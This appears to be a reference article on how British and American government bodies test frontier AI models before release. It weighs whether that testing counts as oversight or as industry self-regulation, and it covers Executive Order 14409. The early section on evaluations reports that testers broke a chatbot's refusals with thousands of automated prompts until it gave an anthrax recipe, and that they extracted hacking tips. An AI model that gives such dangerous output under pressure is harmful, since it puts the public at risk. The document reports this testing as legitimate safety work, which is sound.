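# Government agencies working with frontier AI developers on safety, and whether this is self-regulation

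## How government agencies came to test frontier AI models

Since 2023, government agencies in Britain and the United States have tested some of the most capable AI models before their public release. Two bodies do most of this work: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a center inside the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that has traditionally focused on measurement. The American center has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither body can order a company to hand over a model, so both test by agreement with the companies. People disagree about whether this arrangement is public oversight, industry self-regulation, or something in between.

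### Frontier developers and pre-deployment evaluation

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because "frontier" is a relative term, the models it covers change from year to year. The models' generality matters more for safety. A model that drafts letters can also write software and answer questions about chemistry. Nobody can determine its dangers from its intended use, so someone has to test it.

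A pre-deployment evaluation is a trial of this kind held before release, and it covers both the model's abilities and its safeguards. A test of abilities measures what the model can do for a user who wants its help. UK AISI sets models a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which usually takes a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish much faster, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A test of safeguards measures whether the model refuses what it should, and how long it keeps refusing under pressure. Times reporters watched four of the institute's staff ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It declined, but after the staff ran a program that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, it supplied a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team took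 about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Some evaluations look more like a written exam. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built with CAISSI, each with a legitimate use and a possible harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67 percent of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Even when a model recognized a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that one reason for governments to own such tests is that models learn the ones that circulate widely, so a score means more when the questions are new to them.

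The timing matters because a release is hard to undo. A company can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but people will already have used it by then. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can no longer change or recall the copies other people have downloaded.

### Why governments needed the companies

In 2023 no government had a frontier model of its own. The models ran on computers that their developers owned or rented, and outsiders could use an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. Neither Britain nor the United States had a law requiring companies to let the government test models before release, so both governments asked the companies for access.

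The shortage of people was as serious. The AI Security Institute's chair recalled in its *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) that when he arrived in June 2023, the responsible British department employed one AI researcher, the minister's policy adviser. Within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and by May 2026 it had a staff of about 100. Some of them came from the companies whose models they now test, which was probably unavoidable because few other places taught the necessary skills. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reported that many of them had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

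By the time of the 2024 progress report, the British government had committed £1.5 billion to AI computing for its own use and for universities. That is a large sum for a research budget, but American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure by 2026. The testing bodies have even less money. The British institute has £360 million in public funding, and its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Neither sum would let a government build a rival to the models it wants to examine, but a testing body doesn't need its own model if the companies give it access to theirs.

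Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street in 2023, and the institute grew out of that meeting. Sunak recalled them telling him that the pace of development had surprised even them. This could be evidence that the industry invited scrutiny or that it helped design the scrutiny it got, and the meeting alone does not show which.

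### From Bletchley Park to CAISSI

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. Separately, 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations.

The dispute over what to call these arrangements was already present in the official texts from the summit, which differ on how much countries and companies had agreed to. In the chair's statement, the UK government wrote that they had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Its press release of 2 November made the more modest claim that governments had a role in seeing that external safety testing occurs (UK government, 2023). Under the second wording, a government could let others decide what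 to test and when, which it would decide itself if it led the testing.

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the same summit. According to the UK government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes, 2 November 2023* (2023), the institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the models due the following year. By spring 2024, it had tested one frontier model before deployment. It had also tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, got past their safeguards.

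The American institute came out of an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. It signed its first agreements with developers, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. NIST said the agreements built on Biden's order and on voluntary commitments that developers had made to the White House. NIST's news record also lists a joint pre-deployment evaluation by the two institutes.

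Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, and on 3 June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In explaining the change, he complained about regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk reported, though he also indicated that safety concerns would stay. According to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan hearing charter* (2026), Lutnick also restructured the institute, and its first task became to serve as the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing and research.

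The center kept evaluating models, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's, though many people had expected it to drop testing and concentrate on speeding up AI. In the spring of 2026, the administration's interest in testing grew. That April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

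On 5 May the American center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form, so five companies now had agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. A month later President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up voluntary government review of certain models before release.

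The testing center's latest renaming appears to reflect a change in vocabulary more than a change in policy. At the end of September 2026, Trump issued an executive order that rebranded AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The State Department later extended the phrase to emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, 2026). By 12 October, the testing center's name also included the phrase, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) refers to it as CAISSI.

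NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's mandate, which still begins with being the industry's point of contact. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An inspectorate would not normally both test American models for danger and argue against foreign rules that might bind their makers. The two jobs need not conflict, though, since a government can want to know what a model does and still dislike another country's law.

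### Oversight or self-policing

Supporters of these arrangements say, roughly, that government agencies now work alongside the developers and no longer leave oversight to the industry. The British government came close to this claim in 2023, when it presented the Bletchley agreement as a move away from the earlier division of responsibility. Sunak was blunter in 2026, telling The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that this was a job for democratic institutions. Axios likewise described the May 2026 agreements as the government "deepening its oversight".

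Agencies clearly work alongside developers, with five companies under agreement in the United States and dozens of evaluations completed. It is less certain that this has taken oversight out of the industry's hands. An agency can find that a model is dangerous and have no power to act, and the British institute has no regulatory power. But a company that shows its unreleased model to government testers is in a different position from one that tests alone and chooses what to report.

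Some critics also worried from the start that the partnership could do harm even if the tests were good, by making a few firms the government's natural partners. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute and one of three civil society representatives at the summit table in Bletchley, praised the testing commitments but warned that governments risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", as quoted in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

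Officials in Washington also describe these arrangements in different ways. On 29 September 2026, after signing a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He said the companies understood "that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). When the Commerce Department announced its agreements in May, it said they enabled "government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available".

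The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because Trump was talking about the companies and the accord, and Commerce about tests by its own center. But four of the six companies whose leaders signed the accord (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) also have testing agreements with the center. The president therefore described these four as policing themselves, while the Commerce Department described them as undergoing government evaluation.

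Governments have mostly not built a system for AI like drug approval, in which a regulator can keep a product off the market, but people may picture one when they hear "government evaluation." The term "self-policing" can also mislead, because outsiders do look at the models. The choice of words matters most to legislators. The case for a new statute is weaker if a public body already oversees the developers, but if the companies are in substance overseeing themselves, the statute is still missing. Trump said on the day of the accord that he would never stifle the technology's growth. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories wrote in the accord that, over time, it might make sense to turn its steps into law.

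## What self-regulation means, and six questions that tell it apart

President Trump's "self-policing" and the Commerce Department's "government evaluation" were not technical terms. Scholars of regulation and the civil servants who write guides for ministries have technical terms for such arrangements, which they have argued about since the 1980s. Their definitions agree fairly well at the extremes but conflict over agreements between a government and a company that no statute requires. Most government testing of AI models is based on such agreements.

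### Direct regulation and self-regulation

In direct regulation, a public authority writes a rule, checks whether companies obey it and punishes those that don't. Its critics call this "command and control". In *Decentring Regulation* (2001), the legal scholar Julia Black warned that the phrase is more a caricature than a description of any working system. She thought people mostly use it for whatever they dislike about regulation, such as rigid or badly aimed rules.

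Under self-regulation, companies do these jobs themselves, individually or through an association. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) that self-regulation differs from government regulation only in who the regulator is, meaning whoever creates the rule and imposes the consequences. The content of the rules doesn't matter, because a trade association or a ministry can impose rigid requirements or leave companies a good deal of freedom. Coglianese noted that one body may create a rule and another enforce it, but he treated this as unusual, and his test does not settle what to call such a case.

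*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) divides the work of regulation more finely, comparing a self-regulating company to a small state. The company writes its own rules as a legislature, watches for violations as an executive, and punishes and corrects them as a court. A government can delegate one of these functions and keep the others, so self-regulation is a matter of degree.

Their case for delegating starts from how little governments manage to inspect. By one 1989 estimate, the American government monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected 45 percent of its members under a program that federal law provided for. A year later the government's Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association.

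Company inspectors can also be more thorough than government inspectors. Braithwaite found that an American drug company's headquarters sent three inspectors to an Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. A quality manager at a drug company told him about slipping weak samples into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would catch them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this.

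Ayres and Braithwaite picked these examples to illustrate an argument, and the drug companies with such inspection teams were among the more reputable ones, so the examples are better evidence of what company inspectors can do than of what they usually do. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves wrote that companies may be more capable of regulating their own business without being more willing to do it. A voluntary program will stop violations that cost the company money or make no difference to it, and even some profitable ones if managers want their staff to take compliance seriously. Companies will commonly ignore recommendations that go further.

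### The types in between

Ayres and Braithwaite used "co-regulation" to mean self-regulation by an industry association with some government oversight or approval. One of their examples is a code for computerized supermarket checkouts in Australia. The retailers' association negotiated it with consumer groups and the Trade Practices Commission, a government body. Customers who noticed they had been charged the wrong price got the item free, so shoppers could enforce the code themselves. The retailers also benefited, because the code replaced a stricter bill that would have required a price on every item.

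The European Union settled on a narrower meaning. Its institutions first agreed on common definitions of co-regulation and self-regulation in 2003, according to *Better lawmaking Information Note 2*. Under the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), co-regulation needs a legislative act. The legislature sets the objectives and entrusts recognized parties in the field, such as companies, unions or associations, with meeting them. Those parties may work out the practical details in voluntary agreements, which the Commission checks against the law. The act must also provide for cases where someone fails to comply or the agreement breaks down. A committee of the Parliament recommended rejecting any co-regulation law without explicit provisions for verification and "call-back", according to the European Parliament's *Better law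 making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003).

The same agreement defines self-regulation as companies, unions, non-governmental organizations or associations adopting common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". The institutions ruled out both methods where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. The 2003 definitions still state the strict view clearly, although the institutions have since moved to replace the agreement, according to the Council of the EU's *Better law-making agreement*.

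Braithwaite first proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982, in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, and later developed the idea with Ayres. Under this proposal, the government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After public interest groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. It may not approve rules that fall below the minimum set by the legislature. The company then runs and pays for its own inspection group, and government inspectors mainly check whether that group is independent and tough enough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaking the company's own approved rules is also an offense.

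Their main example was corporate accounting. Most countries asked companies for "true and fair" accounts, a phrase so vague that a defendant could nearly always find an eminent accountant to vouch for its methods. Detailed rules would have been easier to enforce, but no single set would suit both a bank and a small manufacturer. If each company wrote specific rules for itself and an agency approved them, a prosecutor would only have to show that the company had broken its own rules.

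Meta-regulation means that the state supervises how companies regulate themselves. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) presented meta-regulation and self-regulation as alternatives to the conventional choice between leaving companies complete discretion and removing it by threatening sanctions. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) defined meta-regulation as deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations. That is broader than enforced self-regulation, because a government can induce companies to write rules without approving them or punishing breaches. The two overlap, however, because in the best-known form of meta-regulation, according to *What is meta-regulation?*, a business develops its own rules and submits them to the regulator for approval, which is a large part of Braithwaite's model.

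According to *It Runs in the Family* (2010), the advantages of this kind of supervision depend on "a rare combination" of high regulatory capacity, a stable agenda and political support. A supervisor has to understand a company's internal system well enough to see where it is weak, and the American testing center, with its small budget, may struggle to do that for some of the largest companies in the world.

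### Black's four kinds of self-regulation

Black classified self-regulation by how involved the state is. She set out the typology in *Constitutionalising Self-Regulation* (1996) and restated it in 2001. It applies to collective self-regulation, in which an industry or profession acts as a group.

- Mandated self-regulation: the government requires or designates a group to write and enforce norms within a broad framework that the government sets.
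- Sanctioned self-regulation: the group writes the rules and the government approves them. ("Sanctioned" here means approved, not punished.)
- Coerced self-regulation: the industry writes and imposes rules because the government has threatened to legislate.
- Voluntary self-regulation: the government has no part in it, direct or indirect.

Three of the four kinds involve a government, so on Black's usage an arrangement can be self-regulation even if officials took part in it. The coerced kind is probably the hardest to recognize, because a code can omit the threat that led to it. Black acknowledged that some writers call this kind co-regulation, but it would meet the EU's definition of that term only if a legislative act lay behind it.

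### Whether a government partner changes the label

Almost every source uses a different name for a voluntary agreement between one company and one agency. Under the EU's definitions, it is neither self-regulation, because the company has not adopted guidelines with its peers, nor co-regulation, because no legislature has set the agreement's objectives.

In its guide to regulation, as Black described it, the Australian government used "self-regulation" only for cases where industry writes the rules and is solely responsible for enforcing them. It classed agreements between industry and government as "quasi-regulation", along with other rules that lack legal force but have some form of government "halo". Other writers call such agreements "self-regulation". Black's example was the voluntary effort to cut greenhouse gases in Australia, where the government's agreements with individual firms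 had no legal underpinning.

Black suggested treating such bilateral regulation as a separate technique. She observed that it takes many forms, including Dutch environmental covenants and an agreement between the main sellers of financial derivatives and the US Federal Reserve. Even a broadcasting license could count. This seems right, but the category is of limited use for working out who is in charge, because it covers both licenses that a broadcaster legally needs to operate and voluntary agreements that a company can decline and carry on as before.

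Writers also disagree about whether self-regulation has to be voluntary. Many treat voluntariness as its hallmark, but the Canadian government asserted in its guide that "there is nothing voluntary about self regulation", because it used the term for powers that the state delegates to professions such as law or medicine. The EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, held in *Self-regulation and co-regulation* that both may arise spontaneously or "be imposed". The Penguin Companion to European Union describes self-regulation as voluntary but often encouraged by the Commission. The broadest usage Black found was that of Britain's National Consumer Council, which counted even a regulator's official guidance as self-regulation if the industry had some input.

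People have reasons to prefer one definition of self-regulation over another. Supporters associate the term with flexible, well-informed rules, while opponents consider it a sham. Black reported that when a government relies on self-regulation, observers often conclude that the government is not serious about the problem. Official guides in Australia and Britain advised against it for particularly high-risk activities. An official who wants credit for overseeing a dangerous technology will therefore favor a definition that excludes any arrangement with a government role, and a critic of that official will favor one that allows for such a role.

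It is also unclear whether testing is regulation at all. Black proposed defining regulation as a sustained and focused attempt to alter the behavior of others according to defined standards or purposes. An agency that only measured what a model could do would not meet this definition, but it probably would if it then pressed the developer for changes. The American institute plans to suggest safety improvements, so its testing may count as regulation.

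### How writers on AI use the terms

Papers on AI governance mostly use "self-regulation" without defining it, but they tend to mean rules that developers are not compelled to follow. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step. It described voluntary certification as a self-regulatory effort that would go some way toward making developers follow safety standards, but would probably fall short without government intervention, such as a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations, or a licensing system. Some of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so this view was not limited to people outside the industry, though authorship did not imply agreement with every claim.

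In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) cited the limits of self-regulation as one reason to regulate frontier AI. But they began by observing that governments were already starting to regulate it, and their American examples included the voluntary safety commitments that developers made after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. A reader could class those commitments as self-regulation or as the start of its replacement. Schuett and colleagues recommended an approach close to meta-regulation, in which governments would first make high-level safety principles mandatory and have regulators and third parties closely watch how developers comply. They reasoned that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than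 at writing detailed rules.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that is harder to classify. The government would authorize and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. A certified developer would gain protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused its models. Ball called this both private governance and a voluntary regulatory regime. Because it would rest on a statute, it is arguably also co-regulation in the EU's sense, at least if the statute defined the objectives. None of these names is wrong, but a reader would still need to know what the private bodies could do to a developer and what would happen to one that stayed out.

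### The six questions

The labels don't settle the disputed cases, so it is more useful to ask who does each part of the work. This reference's own test, based on the definitions above, has six questions: who writes the standard, who checks, who directs the checker, who learns the result, who decides what follows, and what consequences follow from refusal. Three of them (who writes the standard, who checks and who decides) come from Ayres and Braithwaite's legislature, executive and court. The other three cover ways the company can remain in control of an arrangement that looks public on those counts.

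Public inspectors may carefully check products against a rule that the industry wrote to suit itself. Examining the inspectors would not reveal this, so one has to ask who wrote the standard. For a dangerous technology, the standard includes the threshold at which a result counts as alarming, and whoever sets that threshold can make almost any product pass.

The opposite weakness is a strict public rule that nobody outside the company verifies. Ayres and Braithwaite's nuclear figure shows that this can happen even under a regulator with full legal powers. If the state checks only 1 or 2 percent of what matters, the company is checking the rest.

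An outside auditor may still depend on the company it audits, because the company may choose the auditor, limit what it examines, pay it and replace it the next year. In Black's typology, schemes in which third parties monitor compliance are "verified" self-regulation, whether the third party is an auditor of this kind or a charity that has no obligations to the company. Employees can also have some independence, as in Braithwaite's compliance group, where the law protects their findings from their own managers. Public agencies need the same scrutiny, because an agency can come to serve the industry it oversees, which is known as regulatory capture.

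Even a competent and independent tester may have promised to keep its findings confidential. Then only the company can act on them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the results were good or bad. The EU institutions demanded that both self-regulation and co-regulation be transparent. Coglianese included disclosure among the things a rule can require, since customers and shareholders may put pressure on a company once they have the information. Who learns the results also determines whether anyone can check the answers to the other questions.

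Even a published finding may change nothing if the company decides how to respond to it. The tester is then an adviser, and Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about recommendations that cost money applies. The power to decide can be less than a power to ban, such as a power to delay a product or attach conditions to its sale.

All of this assumes that the company has agreed to take part. People often confuse the question of who decides with the question of what happens to a company that refuses. In Ball's scheme, a private body would decide whether a developer had earned its certificate, but a developer that chose not to apply would lose only the protection from lawsuits. A company that refuses may face a legal penalty, forgo a benefit, or risk a harsher law. The risk of a harsher law separates Black's coerced self-regulation from the voluntary kind.

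### A scale for the answers

Each answer can be scored 0 if the matter lies with the company, 1 if the company and a public body share it, and 2 if it lies with a public body. "The company" includes any association it forms with its competitors. The scale was created for this report and is not established in the literature.

| Question | 0: the company | 1: shared | 2: a public body |
|---|---|---|---|
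| Who writes the standard? | The company or its association | The company drafts and a public body approves, or they write it together | A public body, which may consult the industry |
| Who checks? | Staff of the company or association | The company and a public body each do part, or an outside firm does it | Staff of a public body |
| Who directs the checker? | The company sets the scope and can end the work | Both have a say in the scope or the choice of checker | A public body sets the scope and the company cannot end the work |
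| Who learns the result? | Whoever the company chooses to tell | A public body, but the company can limit what it publishes | A public body, which may publish its findings |
| Who decides what follows? | The company | A public body can delay the product or attach conditions | A public body can forbid the product |
| What does refusal cost? | Nothing that a public body controls | A lost benefit or a credible threat of law | A legal penalty or a ban on sale |

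The scores show who performs each function, not how well they perform it. An association's inspectors would score 0 for checking and the government's would score 2, even though the securities dealers' association inspected a far larger share of its members than the government did of the remaining dealers.

The total of the six scores, which ranges from 0 to 12, can be misleading. Suppose a public agency writes a set of tests, directs the testing and publishes the results, while the company remains free to release whatever it likes and to refuse the next round. In the order of the table, the scores are 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, for a total of 8. Now suppose the company and the agency share the first four functions, but the agency can forbid a product and no company may sell one without going through the process. The scores are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, which also total 8, although only this second agency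 can keep a dangerous product off the market.

Adding the scores is misleading because it treats the functions as substitutes, as if better testing could make up for having no power to act on the results. Multiplying the scores would avoid this, since any zero makes the product zero (the first arrangement gets 0 and the second gets 4). But a scheme with one zero would then score the same as one with six, and some zeros do less damage than others. For example, a company might do all the checking itself and still be under effective public control if a regulator received the results, could forbid the product and could prosecute false reports.

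A zero for refusal is more serious, because every other score then holds only while the company chooses to stay. A zero for the decision means that all the findings are only advice. It therefore seems best to keep the six scores separate and look at the zeros first. Another reason not to do much arithmetic with the scores is that the steps on the scale are unequal. The gap between no approval and shared approval may be much larger or much smaller than the gap between shared approval and full public control.

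### Two cases outside AI

The first case is an industry code with no state role. A trade association publishes the code, and its members report on their own compliance. The association's staff investigate complaints and keep their findings private. The association can expel a member that breaks the code, but that member can go on selling its products, and a company that never joined loses nothing that a public body controls. The case scores 0 on all six questions. It is what Black calls voluntary self-regulation, and it fits the EU's wording, "amongst themselves and for themselves". Under the Canadian guide it would be a voluntary code, but few others would hesitate to call it self-regulation.

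Drug approval in the United States is close to the other end, though it does not get full marks. Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the standard of safety and effectiveness, which scores 2. Checking scores 1, because the manufacturer runs and pays for the clinical trials, usually through doctors and contractors it hires, while FDA staff review the data and can inspect the trial sites. Direction of the checkers also scores 1, because the manufacturer designs the trials but the FDA can object to the design or halt a trial. The manufacturer must submit its results, and the FDA publishes reviews of the drugs it approves, leaving out trade secrets, which scores 2. The last two questions also score 2 each, because the FDA decides whether the drug may go on sale, and a manufacturer that skips the process may not lawfully sell it.

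The scores for drug approval are 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. The companies do most of the testing, but hardly anyone calls this self-regulation, because they cannot sell a drug until the agency approves it.

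## Who writes the standards: the June 2026 order and its classified tests

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told several agencies to write a standard for AI developers within 60 days. The agencies have kept most of it from the public, whereas an American drug company can look up the standard its product must meet. Anyone trying to find out who wrote the AI standard has to rely on the text of the order, a leaked draft of an earlier version, and what people who saw the later documents told reporters.

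The answer may also differ between parts of the standard. A developer that submits a model for review needs to know what the tests measure, what score would lead the government to treat the model as dangerous, and what officials may do with the model while they have it. An agency could write the tests alone and still negotiate the other terms with the industry.

### How the order works

Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, assigns the drafting of the standard to three departments: the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), and Homeland Security. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications, and Homeland Security acts through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three must consult other officials, including the National Cyber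 Director in the White House and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. NIST houses the government's main AI testing center, but under the order it only advises on the standard.

The departments first had to build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests that measa how well AI models can hack. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Hacking is the only ability the order mentions here, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping with a biological weapon would apparently not be covered.

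The order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but need not consult NIST. The phrase is ambiguous. The preceding sentence is about determining where to set the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) took the phrase to mean that the NSA decides which models meet the threshold. On either reading, developers have no part in the decision, though the agencies may share their assessments with them "as appropriate".

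The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) highlighted the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Federal agencies typically publish proposed standards and invite comments, which they cannot do when a standard is classified. The firm added that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold.

The departments' other task was to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". It has to let a developer do the following:

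- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to select "trusted partners", which get the model early

The 30 days come before the planned release to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. News reports often shortened this to 30 days before launch.

In a final clause, Trump ruled out reading this section of the order as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws, such as the export control powers that the Commerce Department used on two Anthropic models ten days later.

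Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments, and quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who wrote that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all". This is true of released models, which the NSA can test like any other user. For an unreleased model, the agency would normally need the developer's help, so a developer that did not take part could probably avoid the label until launch.

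The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model, relies on existing budgets, and does not indicate what resources the benchmark will get. It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the agencies draw the criteria narrowly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) was more hopeful. It described a government benchmark for detecting when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold as the foundation for a workable mandatory regime, even though Trump had just ruled one out.

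### The May draft and why Trump dropped it

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. Politico then published the seven-page draft. PPC Land (2026) described the draft as having the same classified benchmark, the same role for the NSA director and the same clause against licensing, so it was voluntary too. The main difference was the period of government access, which was up to 90 days in the draft. The signed order also has the Commerce Secretary work through NIST's director, which Washington Technology did not find in the draft.

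Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), his adviser David Sacks "hated it", and one source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI both spoke to Trump between the evening before the signing and the next morning. A tech industry source questioned whether a company could still share a model with allied governments for their own safety tests during the 90 days, and why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding security flaws, which CISA and NIST usually do.

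AI companies were divided over the order. PPC Land reported that OpenAI supported it, and according to Fortune (2026), officials had briefed leading AI companies on its content. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government was also divided, and that the Commerce Department, security officials and aides friendly to the industry had fought over who would control the policy.

The signed order shortened the window from 90 days to 30 but left the Treasury in charge of the process, so critics got only one of the two changes they wanted. Because both texts are public, this is the best available evidence that companies influenced the order. It isn't conclusive, since Trump disliked regulation anyway and might have shortened the window without hearing from anyone. The change concerned the terms of access, and the clauses on the benchmark and the NSA stayed largely the same.

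Trump signed the shorter version without a ceremony. The White House wrote on social media that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune, 2026).

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had met its deadline, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the National Cyber Director's office had sent them the draft, and the three companies submitted their edits jointly. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House in late July to discuss details of the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The companies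 may therefore have had input on the tests themselves as well as on the terms of access.

Officials went through the finished framework with companies at the White House on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and other reports also list Google. Uninvited companies received no official information about the framework's contents, and the White House had no plan to publish it. The White House still had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

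Most of what the public knows comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from several people who had heard about the meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either term. Various officials share the review, with no single office in charge, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees" would have limited access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. The word could also mean government staff, since the order calls for protection against insider risk.

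If the leaks are accurate, the framework is narrower than the order because it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download and which are the hardest to recall. The order did not distinguish between open and closed models. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang advocates open models, took part in the meetings, and Huang had seen Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). These contacts might explain the exclusion, but no published document connects them to it. A more ordinary explanation is that a voluntary American scheme could do little about the open models that worry Washington most. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

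Smaller developers objected to the secrecy and the exclusion. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Nolan found that even companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit them. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models because they were "government-approved". Others thought companies trying to catch up would benefit because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles than the leaders.

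### Which developers say they took part

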